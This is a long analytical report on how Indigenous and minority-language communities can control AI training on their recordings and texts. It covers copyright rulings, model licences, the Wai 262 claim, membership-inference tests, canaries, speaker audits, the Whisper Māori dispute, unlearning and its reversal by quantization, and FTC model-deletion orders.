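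A company that trained a chatbot on 100 languages would be much more like Anthropic or Meta. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) reports growing agreement among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, meaning it puts the works to a new purpose, which favours fair use. Under current rulings, then, American copyright law is most useful against a small direct competitor and least useful against the largest developers.

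An appeal court could change this. The Third Circuit heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026, the first federal appeal on fair use in AI training, according to Baker Botts. Contreras listed no decision as of 30 July. Even a clear ruling might not apply to chatbots, because Ross's tool was not generative and the material Ross copied was relatively uncreative (Jahner, 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). The case is therefore more relevant to a speech recogniser trained on plain sentences than to a model that writes novels.

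### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain an elder's story, anyone who copies the weights also copies the story, so the community may have a claim against a company it never dealt with. If the weights don't contain the story, the community's copyright claim over training applies only to whoever trained the model.

Models store numbers rather than text, but they can reproduce some passages from their training data, which researchers call memorisation. If a model gives each correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 0.99, it will produce a whole 50-token passage with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is practically zero.

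In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that lyrics count as reproductions both when a language model memorises them and when they appear in its replies. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court applied the EU mining exception to building the dataset but not to training. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court thought memorised lyrics served no further analytical purpose. The ruling conflicts with Szpunar's broader reading of the exception. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reported that OpenAI planned to appeal.

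The High Court in London reached the opposite result the same month. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over a model trained outside the UK. Getty argued in part that Stability had imported an infringing article into the UK. According to IRIS Merlin, the judge held that the model's weights were purely the product of learned patterns and did not store Getty's pictures.

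The facts explain some of the difference. In London, the judge noted that there was no evidence the model had memorised any of Getty's works (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025), while ChatGPT had reproduced the German lyrics. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version brings weights into the UK. Even if Getty wins, a company could therefore probably avoid the import claim by running the model on foreign servers.

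American courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but they have not decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. Lemley used to represent defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Anthropic and Meta, but the test he and Cooper predict wouldn't always favour developers, because some models would count as infringing copies.

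Under that test, a community's chances would depend on the model. Models tend to memorise text that is repeated many times in training, so a small model trained repeatedly on the same 100 hours of stories may well reproduce some of them. A huge chatbot trained on a story only once probably won't reproduce it. A speech recogniser only transcribes the audio it is given, so there are few ways to extract a story from it.

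### Use restrictions attached to models

Copyright in the data often doesn't bind later users, so developers have tried putting rules on the model itself. Researchers proposed Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) in 2018, as Tarkowski notes. These allow fairly free copying and adaptation but forbid a list of uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a fine-tuned version must include the same restrictions. McDuff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, put adoption at about 40,000 software and model repositories by the end of 2023. BLOOM, a multilingual language model from an international group of researchers, was released under one of these licences. The adoption figure doesn't measure how many users obeyed the terms.

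Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that such terms are enforceable in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A copyright licence needs a work that copyright protects, and a model's weights may not qualify because American law requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party. A contract claim can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state law that creates rights equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

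Relying on American contract law has a related weakness. *Contractual Override (2025)* points out that the US Copyright Act makes owners' exclusive rights subject to exceptions, including fair use. A developer could argue that a community shouldn't be able to use a contract to remove a freedom that Congress deliberately left to the public. American courts have disagreed about when a contract can do this.

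Henderson and Lemley also object on policy grounds. They argue that many terms discourage honest research and competition, and give companies something like ownership over material that should be free. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes their line about "a certain hypocrisy" in developers who call their own training on public data fair use and then forbid others to do the same. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

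The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to a community that trained only on recordings its members agreed to give. The argument about authorship is strongest in the United States. New Zealand and British law recognise copyright in some computer-generated works and give it to whoever made the necessary arrangements, though it is untested whether a file of weights qualifies. Gated access to the weights would strengthen a contract claim.

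Unenforced terms can still change behaviour, because a large company's lawyers may reject a model with unclear restrictions before anyone sues. But this works best on cautious companies, which are not the users a community worries about most. Henderson and Lemley want legislation, which could reach the others, but they accept that until it passes, developers without enforceable terms have fewer tools against harmful uses. A small people may wait a long time for a parliament to protect it.

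### Law made for Indigenous knowledge

New Zealand has been debating a more direct solution since October 1991, when six claimants brought the Wai 262 case to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. The claimants complained that intellectual property law allowed offensive uses of Māori knowledge and let outsiders acquire rights in it without the consent of its guardians or any benefit to them. In its 2011 report, the tribunal agreed that the law failed to protect this knowledge, according to *Intellectual Property, Mātauranga Māori, and Māori Data* (Sterling, Riddle and colleagues, 2021).

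The tribunal based its proposals on guardianship instead of ownership. It gave the most protection to what it called *taonga* ("treasure") works, which express Māori knowledge, relate to ancestral connections, contain traditional narratives and have living guardians. It proposed that guardians have a say before anyone exploited these works commercially. An elder's account of her tribe's origins would probably qualify, but a sentence about the weather that a volunteer read aloud for Te Hiku probably would not, even though the language itself is a taonga. The proposals might therefore protect the archive's oldest interviews but not much of the data that trained its speech recogniser.

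They would also do little about material already in the public domain. Guardians could object only to offensive uses, and users would have no duty to share benefits. A company could train a chatbot on published legends and sell it, as long as it didn't use the legends offensively. Critics whom Sterling and colleagues cite complain that Māori would rarely have full authority and would mostly depend on advisory bodies.

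The government didn't set out a programme for responding, called Te Pae Tawhiti, until 2019. The most concrete legal change since then concerns plants. The Plant Variety Rights Act 2022 lets a Māori committee block exclusive rights over a new variety of a native plant if those rights would harm the guardians' relationship with the plant. No committee has similar power over models trained on Māori stories. A 2014 law gives the tribe Ngāti Toa a right to be credited for "Ka Mate", the haka that New Zealand's rugby team made famous. The tribe can ask a court to declare that someone should have credited it, but it can't use that law to charge a fee or stop a performance.

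The closest international treaty has an even narrower scope. In May 2024 members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them. Under the treaty, a company seeking a patent on a medicine based on a plant and a people's knowledge of its uses must disclose where the plant came from and which people supplied the knowledge. The treaty doesn't itself require their consent or any payment. A country that joins can't cancel a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose this information, but it may impose penalties after the grant if there was fraud.

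A developer that trains a model on the same people's stories would have nothing to disclose, because the treaty covers only patents that depend on genetic resources. The treaty takes effect three months after 15 parties have joined, and within four years of then its members must review whether to extend the disclosure duty to other kinds of intellectual property. WIPO has held separate negotiations over songs, stories and other cultural expressions for more than two decades, but they had not produced a treaty when members adopted this one.

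## How can a community find out that its rules are being broken?

Farmers on a village canal can monitor one another with almost no effort, because a farmer waiting for her turn can walk up the channel and see whether her neighbour's gate is still open. For AI, Garrido-Merchán takes Ostrom's monitoring principle to mean that people can audit where data came from and how models behave.

Speakers of a language have no single place where they can see their rules being broken, and a company may train a model on a copied archive years after taking it. They may never learn of a breach unless they look for it, and every way of looking has drawbacks.

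### Access records

The simplest method is to keep the data with a host that requires a login and records who downloaded which version, and when. Some platforms, such as Mozilla Data Collective, also verify users' identities, so each entry in the log should belong to a real person or firm. Suppose an unfamiliar company releases a surprisingly good speech recogniser for the community's language. The steward can check whether the company downloaded the recordings and, if it did, ask how it used them. If the company isn't in the log, it may have got a copy from someone else or made its own recordings.

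The log on Mozilla's platform doesn't record what happens to data after it is downloaded. Some owners want their data used only in their own region or only for research, and the log can't show whether users comply. The platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, acknowledged at its launch that mechanisms for enforcing such custom terms did not yet exist, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective*.

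A steward that keeps the model on its own server can see much more of how it is used. For example, a bank's telephone line sends short calls, mostly in office hours. If the bank's account starts sending thousands of hours of old radio programmes overnight, someone is probably using the steward's model to label a new dataset. Te Hiku Media's licence forbids that, and its staff could spot it from the volume of requests without listening to the audio.

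### What developers have to disclose

A community with no log can look at what developers publish about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released earlier have until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

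Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search for summaries in January 2026 found five documents, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One was a Microsoft file that resembled the official form but didn't claim to be a summary. In answer to the form's question about training on public data, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

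OpenAI has since published several summaries of its models' training content. It released *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) three days before enforcement began and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in September. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, still lists models whose summaries the lab could not find, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

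Even a complete summary may reveal very little about a small language. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Smaller companies can list fewer. A village website with twenty stories is unlikely to make the list. Developers give only the main part of each address, so Wikipedia's Māori edition would be listed only as "wikipedia.org", and a family's stories on a social network would be listed only under the network's name. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. A developer that obtained an unlicensed private dataset from a third party has to name it only if the dataset's use is publicly known, so a leaked archive could be described only vaguely as private data.

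One of the five summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found mentions small languages. SpeakLeash, the Polish project behind the Bielik model, wrote in an optional comments field that its data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. A Kashubian writer can learn from this that the model was trained on some Kashubian text, but not whether it was trained on her work.

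The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. Answering is voluntary, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. But asking takes only an email, and a community can do it before paying for any tests.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on particular data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it is trained on, so a text from the training data should get a slightly higher probability than a similar text that was not in it. The tester feeds in a text, averages the logarithm of the probability of each token, and flags the text as training data if the average is above a threshold.

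Some texts, such as famous prayers, are easy to predict and will score highly whether or not the developer copied them from the archive. Testers try to correct for this by comparing the score with another model's score, or with how far an ordinary file compressor can shrink the text.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 of these tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish all their training data. It matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best tests scored a seen text above an unseen one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One of the best was the file-compressor method, among the oldest and simplest. On texts from pre-training, the stage in which a model reads most of its data, the tests averaged only about 55%.

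Most of these tests need token probabilities. Anyone can get them from a downloaded model, but companies don't provide them for every chatbot. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) gives Claude as an example of a closed model that doesn't offer the access some tests need.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that measured how much evidence a single document leaves in a model trained on it. The team made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the later training of a small OLMo 2 model. They compared the result with a version the developer had already released, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. Among documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the inserted document's score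 rose more than its partner's in 85% of pairs.

The tests don't reliably identify individual documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a refined version caught 8.8%. No outsider would have such a good comparison model, and the tests that didn't use one caught at most 1.6%.

Repeated texts were much easier to detect. The test detected 79% of scientific papers that appeared eight times in the model's training data, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were also easier to detect than long papers. If this holds for other languages, a dictionary with a fixed layout may be easier to detect than an elder's story.

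Testing a whole collection works better, because random differences between documents tend to cancel out when the tester averages them. Let *m* be the average gain of an inserted document over its partner, and *s* the standard deviation of that gain across pairs. To catch 80% of real cases with a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester needs about

*n* = (2.49 × *s*/*m*)²

pairs. Banaei and colleagues measured *m* = 0.0221 and *s* = 0.0309, which gives 12.1, or 13 whole pairs. When they used an earlier published version of the model for comparison, as an outsider could, they needed 87. An archive with a few hundred stories could manage that if it had good partners for them.

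### The missing comparison

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, can't give convincing evidence against a commercial model because nobody outside the company can establish the test's false-alarm rate. To measure it, outsiders would have to train the same model again without the community's archive and see how often the test still flagged the archive's texts. They have neither the company's data nor the money to do this.

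Testers therefore use substitutes, such as texts written after the model's training ended. But these texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so a model can score them differently from older texts even if it trained on neither. Shi and colleagues found that a test's measured accuracy could change by up to 42 percentage points when they stopped matching seen and unseen texts.

Unpublished drafts are an unreliable comparison for a different reason, which is that a model can learn the published version from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because the name appears so often on the rest of the web. The same problem arises with a published legend if tourist websites retell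 it.

Banaei and colleagues showed that a poor comparison can give badly wrong results. They compared sets of 13 scientific papers that the model had not trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers. Most of the inserted text came from other scientific papers, and this had raised the scores of all scientific papers. Testing more papers wouldn't have helped, because the error was the same for the whole group. An archive that compared its elders' stories with news bulletins could make the same mistake.

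An archive can create a valid comparison by pairing similar stories before release and flipping a coin to decide which story in each pair to publish and which to keep private. Speakers then lose public access to half the paired stories, and the method doesn't work for anything the archive has already put online.

### Planting a phrase

Canaries are unique invented items hidden in a dataset. Nobody needs the unused ones, so holding them back doesn't deprive anyone of useful data. A steward writes ten phrases of the same kind, such as an invented person from an invented village, then plants one at random in the dataset and keeps the other nine secret. Later, the steward ranks all ten by the probability the model gives each one.

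If the model never saw the dataset, the planted phrase has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first. This is true even if one phrase sounds so much more natural than the rest that the model always ranks it first, because the steward had only a 1 in 10 chance of drawing that phrase. Random choice therefore answers the criticism that Zhang and colleagues make of ordinary membership tests. The nine unplanted phrases are a fair comparison because any of them was equally likely to be planted.

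With *N* candidates, the chance that the planted phrase ranks among the top *k* by luck is at most *k*/*N*. A single planted phrase that ranks first out of ten is weak evidence, but a steward can plant three phrases, each drawn from its own set of ten. The chance that all three rank first by luck is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, and the chance that at least two do is 2.8%.

These figures hold only if the draw is random and the steward reports every planted phrase. Planting thirty and mentioning only the three that ranked first would prove nothing. Someone outside the archive should also hold a dated record of the draw. Zhang and colleagues add that the phrase must not influence anything else online. They suggest putting random-looking text where only a web crawler is likely to read it, such as in a page's hidden code.

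The 1 in 1,000 is the chance of a false alarm, and it doesn't measure how often a canary works. The phrase may appear only once among the trillions of words used to train a large model and have almost no effect on it. The developer may also filter out odd text. Repeating the phrase makes it more likely to affect the model but also easier to find and remove. If the planted phrases rank fourth, seventh and second, the community still doesn't know whether the developer used its data.

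Planting false text can also harm the language. Many families would object to an invented sentence in a grandfather's story, and a student could copy the sentence into a dictionary. Putting canaries in separate invented entries would be better.

Canaries can also make access records more useful. If each of 30 licensees receives a copy with its own three phrases, a match suggests which copy leaked. But across 30 licensees, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per test still gives about a 3% chance of wrongly implicating at least one.

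*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead compares the average log-probability of many planted phrases with that of matched control phrases. It uses a standard test for a difference between two averages, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Averaging can detect an effect too small to rank any single planted phrase above all its comparison phrases. But if the tester picks controls because they look similar, the two groups may differ for reasons other than training, so the tester should decide at random which phrases to plant and which to keep as controls.

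Huang and colleagues developed a method for chatbots that don't provide probabilities. They chose 250 pairs of common words at random and had a language model lightly edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then generated 20,000 pieces of text with the suspect model and counted how many of the secret pairs appeared together unusually often. Because the pairs were random, they could calculate exactly how likely such a count was by chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the method detected the dataset in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for the best rival that also used only generated text.

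The runs all used fine-tuning, where a small dataset has much more influence than in pre-training. The method would also be unacceptable for oral history because it changes the speakers' words. If the editing model knew the language well enough, the method would suit sentences that project staff write for volunteers to read aloud, as in the Māori and Dholuo collections. Huang and colleagues tested it only on text models, so it may not work on speech recognisers.

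### When most suspects are innocent

A test with a reasonable error rate can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose an archive tests 1,000 models from a public repository, and 20 of them were trained on its data against the rules. If the test detects 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 models, it will flag 12 models correctly and 49 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
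|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 flagged models, about 20%, are in breach. An archive that published all 61 names would wrongly accuse the developers of the other 49, who would then have good reason to distrust its next complaint.

A lower false-alarm rate helps most. If canaries also caught 60% of breaches but wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 compliant models, the archive would expect 12 correct accusations and about one false one.

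Testing only models that are more likely to be in breach also helps. Suppose access records narrow the search to 25 models from people who downloaded the data, and 10 of these are in breach. The original test would then flag six of those 10 and, on average, fewer than one of the other 15.

A different kind of evidence, such as a canary, is much more useful than repeating the test on the 61 flagged models. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the second would leave about seven correctly flagged models and two or three wrongly flagged ones. But if a bad comparison set caused the first round's errors, the second round will wrongly flag most of the same models again.

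### Audits by speakers

Even a perfect test for training data would not show whether a model behaves badly. A company could break a data rule by taking an archive without permission, yet build a chatbot that handles winter stories exactly as the elders wish. Another company could follow the data rule and never touch the archive, but its chatbot could still break the norm about those stories by learning them from an old book and telling them in July.

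Proof of training also doesn't show that the training was unauthorised. A company that trained on DhoNam, the Dholuo dataset, may have paid what the dataset's steward asked for.

People who know the language have to read or listen to a model's output to check its behaviour. Te Hiku's specialists already do this before releasing the station's own models, and speakers can do the same with any chatbot that has a public interface. To test the winter rule, they could ask a chatbot in July for stories, with some requests direct and others disguised as homework questions, and count the replies that break the rule.

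An audit that finds no violations is stronger evidence of compliance the more questions it includes. A model that breaks the rule in 3% of replies has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of answering 100 questions without breaking it, so a clean audit of 100 questions can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions. If two fluent speakers each spend two minutes on every reply, checking 300 replies takes 20 hours of their combined time, and the result applies only to the version of the model they tested.

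Auditors make mistakes too. Two speakers from different districts may disagree about whether a word is wrong or just unfamiliar. A community can estimate how often auditors wrongly reject replies by mixing in some written by fluent people, without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors reject 10% of those, a 12% rejection rate for the chatbot is not a reason for concern.

Audits and tests for training data do not reveal what customers do with a model, because using it for surveillance does not change its weights. If the steward runs the server, logs could reveal such use. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, a community has to rely on journalists, court records and people inside the organisation who are willing to talk.

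### Who could pay?

Testing whether a model was trained on a dataset requires a statistician and some computing time, which few archives have. A data platform could run the tests for all its members, since the same skills and software would serve hundreds of datasets. Mozilla Data Collective adds a 5% charge to data sales and reinvests the money in the platform. But the charge brings in only $50 on a $1,000 sale and nothing on a free dataset, so it is unlikely to pay for much testing on its own. Funders who pay for recording could include a few thousand dollars for canaries and later tests in the same grant.

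Licences could shift some of the cost of detecting violations to developers, for example by requiring them to provide token probabilities and pay for an annual test. But licences bind only the developers who sign them, so the community would still have to pay to investigate those who never asked permission.

Audits of conduct have more potential sponsors because people outside the community also need the results. A hospital that buys signing software has a strong reason to pay Deaf signers to check it, and a language commission could audit the main chatbots once a year on everyone's behalf. Developers also have a reason to pay, since audits find errors their own staff can't see. But if a developer also picks the auditors and can withhold the results, the auditors answer to the developer. A developer could instead pay into a fund, while the speakers' organisation chooses the auditors and publishes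 what they find.

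## What can a community do after a breach?

Suppose a steward has concluded from an access log or a planted phrase that a developer broke the rules. The farmers Ostrom studied started with a mild penalty for rule-breaking and raised it if the offence continued. A language community can do much the same in about six steps, each using a different kind of pressure.

1. Ask privately for an explanation or a correction. This works if the developer made an honest mistake, cares what speakers think, or expects worse to follow.
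2. Criticise the developer in public. The criticism has force if customers, funders or staff listen to it.
3. Cut off access. The developer has to need something the steward still controls, such as an API or the next batch of recordings.
4. Refuse to work with the developer again. This hurts most when other communities join in. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that many communities already refuse to deal with a handful of large corporations.
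5. Demand payment. A broken contract gives the demand force, and so does a lawsuit that the other side wants to end, as in the Havasupai case. Otherwise, as Running Wolf pointed out, companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data.
6. Demand removal. The community needs someone who can compel the developer, and the removal has to be technically possible.

### Whisper and 1,381 hours of Māori

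OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Māori made up 1,381 hours, which is 0.2% of the total but more than four times what 2,500 volunteers had recorded for Te Hiku Media's contest. OpenAI has kept the recordings private, so nobody outside the company can check the count or find out whose voices they are.

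Te Hiku's staff responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), a post on the blog of their Papa Reo project. They welcomed the technical advance of one model that transcribes many languages. Extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study* show that they had been excited about fine-tuning Whisper into their own bilingual model, and then began to wonder where the Māori audio had come from. Willison (2023) quotes their main questions: who gave OpenAI access to the data, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release that to everyone.

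They also complained that a government spying on Indigenous groups could fine-tune the public model to do it better. And they argued that only Māori should profit from selling the language as a service, because outsiders had once tried to stamp it out.

OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment. Public criticism has continued, and in November 2026 Hill reported on a workshop by Amber Craig that compared today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the legal theory European powers used to claim Indigenous land. But criticism such as a blog post from Kaitaia puts little commercial pressure on a company with hundreds of millions of customers, very few of whom speak Māori.

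The post did persuade one researcher, mmitchell, to ask for the Māori data to be removed. mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, proposing that the publishers work with Māori to settle how their data could be used, then retrain every version of Whisper without it. Sanchit Gandhi replied, confirming that the multilingual versions had been trained on about 1,400 hours of scraped Māori audio. But only OpenAI had the training data, so no one else could retrain the models.

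Gandhi instead suggested preventing Whisper from identifying speech as Māori. Whisper predicts a label for the language of a recording, then transcribes the recording in that language. A user can set the log-probability of the Māori label to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, so Whisper never predicts it. The setting affects only that user's copy and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who wants to transcribe Māori telephone calls can leave it off.

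Māori speakers may not have wanted removal. The researcher admitted to a "likely botched interpretation" of guardianship. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku joined the discussion and asked what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI got it. OpenAI could have answered these questions without changing the model's weights. Gandhi could explain where FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud by native speakers that OpenAI used to test the model, came from, but not where the training audio came from.

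Removing Māori would also have taken a free tool away from speakers of the language, although not a very accurate one. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports a word error rate for Māori on FLEURS of 38.5% for its best version and 94.5% for its smallest. Te Hiku got its own recogniser's error rate down to 10%, but on a different test.

### Deleting, unlearning and suppressing

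A developer who promises to "remove" a community's data could mean any of four things.

| Remedy | What changes | What remains | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the recordings | The developer can't train on them again | Everything the model learned from them | Anyone, for their own copy |
| Retrain without them | A new model never learns from them | Old copies of the model on other people's computers | Whoever has the rest of the training data and enough computing power |
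| Unlearn them | The weights, so that the model acts as if it had not seen them | Old copies, and perhaps traces that can come back | Anyone with the weights and examples of what to remove |
| Suppress the output | What users see | All the weights | Whoever runs the model |

Of these options, only retraining reliably produces a model that contains nothing from the recordings. Retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, which is why researchers have put so much effort into unlearning.

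Ordinary training lowers the penalty −log *p* on each correct word. A simple form of unlearning raises it on the material to be forgotten, while keeping it low elsewhere. If *U* is the average penalty on the unwanted texts and *R* is the average on texts the model should still handle well, the developer trains the model to make

λ*R* − *U*

as small as possible, where λ sets how much the other texts matter. Suppose the model gives the next word of an elder's story a probability of 0.9, a penalty of about 0.11. If unlearning pushes the probability down to 0.01, the penalty rises to about 4.6 and the model can no longer recite the story. Pushing too hard damages everything else the model does, so developers usually make very small changes to a great many weights.

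Unlearning also requires examples of what the model should forget. To make Whisper forget Māori, OpenAI could use the audio it scraped, but anyone else would have to supply Māori recordings. A community might therefore have to hand over more of its speech to get the speech already taken removed from the model.

### Does removed material come back?

Many people who run a model first compress it to fit on cheaper hardware. They do this by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 possible values.

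Rounding can reverse unlearning by accident. Suppose a weight is 0.231, unlearning changes it to 0.234, and compression rounds to the nearest tenth. Both numbers become 0.2. If that happens to nearly all the weights, the compressed model is almost the same as if nothing had been unlearned.

The real changes are smaller still. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that for a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights, unlearning moves a typical weight by about 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide. If weights are spread evenly within the steps, only about 1 in 840 will round differently afterwards. *QUAIL* (2026) measured this directly and found that with 4-bit compression, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same step as before.

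In 2025, a team led by Zhang (not the Zhang who criticised membership tests) reported that compression restored up to 83% of the removed knowledge. *QUAIL* also found recovery above 80% in some settings. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Compression to 8 bits did not undo the unlearning, but compression to 4 bits brought the material back, even in models that had passed an audit before compression. No method combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

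Some newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one whose results mostly survived 4-bit compression, although the model lost some of its general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results that are more mixed than its summary suggests. Compression brought nothing back on a test with books. On a test with news articles, it raised the score for word-for-word recall from 1.1 to 5.8, which is still low, but it raised the score for knowledge of the articles' content by about half, from 19.4 to 28.8. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) still described many methods as vulnerable.

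A community that accepts unlearning as a remedy should therefore ask the developer to test the compressed model too, and to have speakers of the language do some of the testing. Compression is close to the mildest test of unlearning, because people don't compress a model to recover what it has unlearned. Someone who wanted to recover the stories could train the model a little further.

These experiments used written text such as news, books and biographies, so they give little guidance about Whisper. Removing a particular story from a model is a much narrower task than removing its ability to transcribe a language. A developer with a few dozen hours of Māori speech could probably restore that ability quickly.

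### Orders to delete a model

Deleting the whole model avoids the problem of removing particular data's influence from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required this several times. Its 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica covered any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data taken improperly from Facebook users, according to Mintz (2024). In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete its facial recognition models as well as the photos used to build them. A commissioner quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel complained that, before the Everalbum case, the agency had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from "ill-gotten data".

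Similar settlements followed with the children's diet app Kurbo, the doorbell-camera company Ring and the school platform Edmodo (Locke Lord, 2024). Kurbo also paid $1.5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The amounts were $5.8 million for Ring, which went to customers as refunds, and $6 million for Edmodo, according to Lathrop GPM.

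In the most recent case, a company deleted its data and models without such an order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC began investigating in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid in March 2026. The settlement carries no fine and only bars OkCupid and its parent company from misrepresenting how they handle data. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, but after the settlement Clarifai confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. It is unknown whether other companies have models derived from Clarifai's. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) explains that the legal wrong was OkCupid's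 broken promise to its own users.

The remedy could help a community in some situations. Suppose an American language-learning company promises elders that their recordings will stay in its lessons, then passes them to a firm that clones voices. The FTC could treat this as deception and demand that the company delete whatever it had built with the recordings. Whisper is a much harder case, because a company that scrapes the web has usually promised the speakers nothing. The FTC also decides which cases to bring, so a tribe can complain to it but can't make it act.

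### The Lakota dispute

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, a Native American nation in the northern United States, took most of the six steps against the Lakota Language Consortium, which had worked with it for years. Two non-Native men, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the consortium, which makes dictionaries, textbooks and apps. In 2005, Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder of the tribe, and other people. According to Schafer (2024), most of the consortium's Lakota material came from Standing Rock.

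After Delores died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for the recordings of her voice. He says Ullrich told him the consortium couldn't share them without a grant. When he posted his own lessons on Facebook, he received a copyright notice. The Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty* states the critics' complaint that the consortium merely organised the people's own intellectual property and then copyrighted it.

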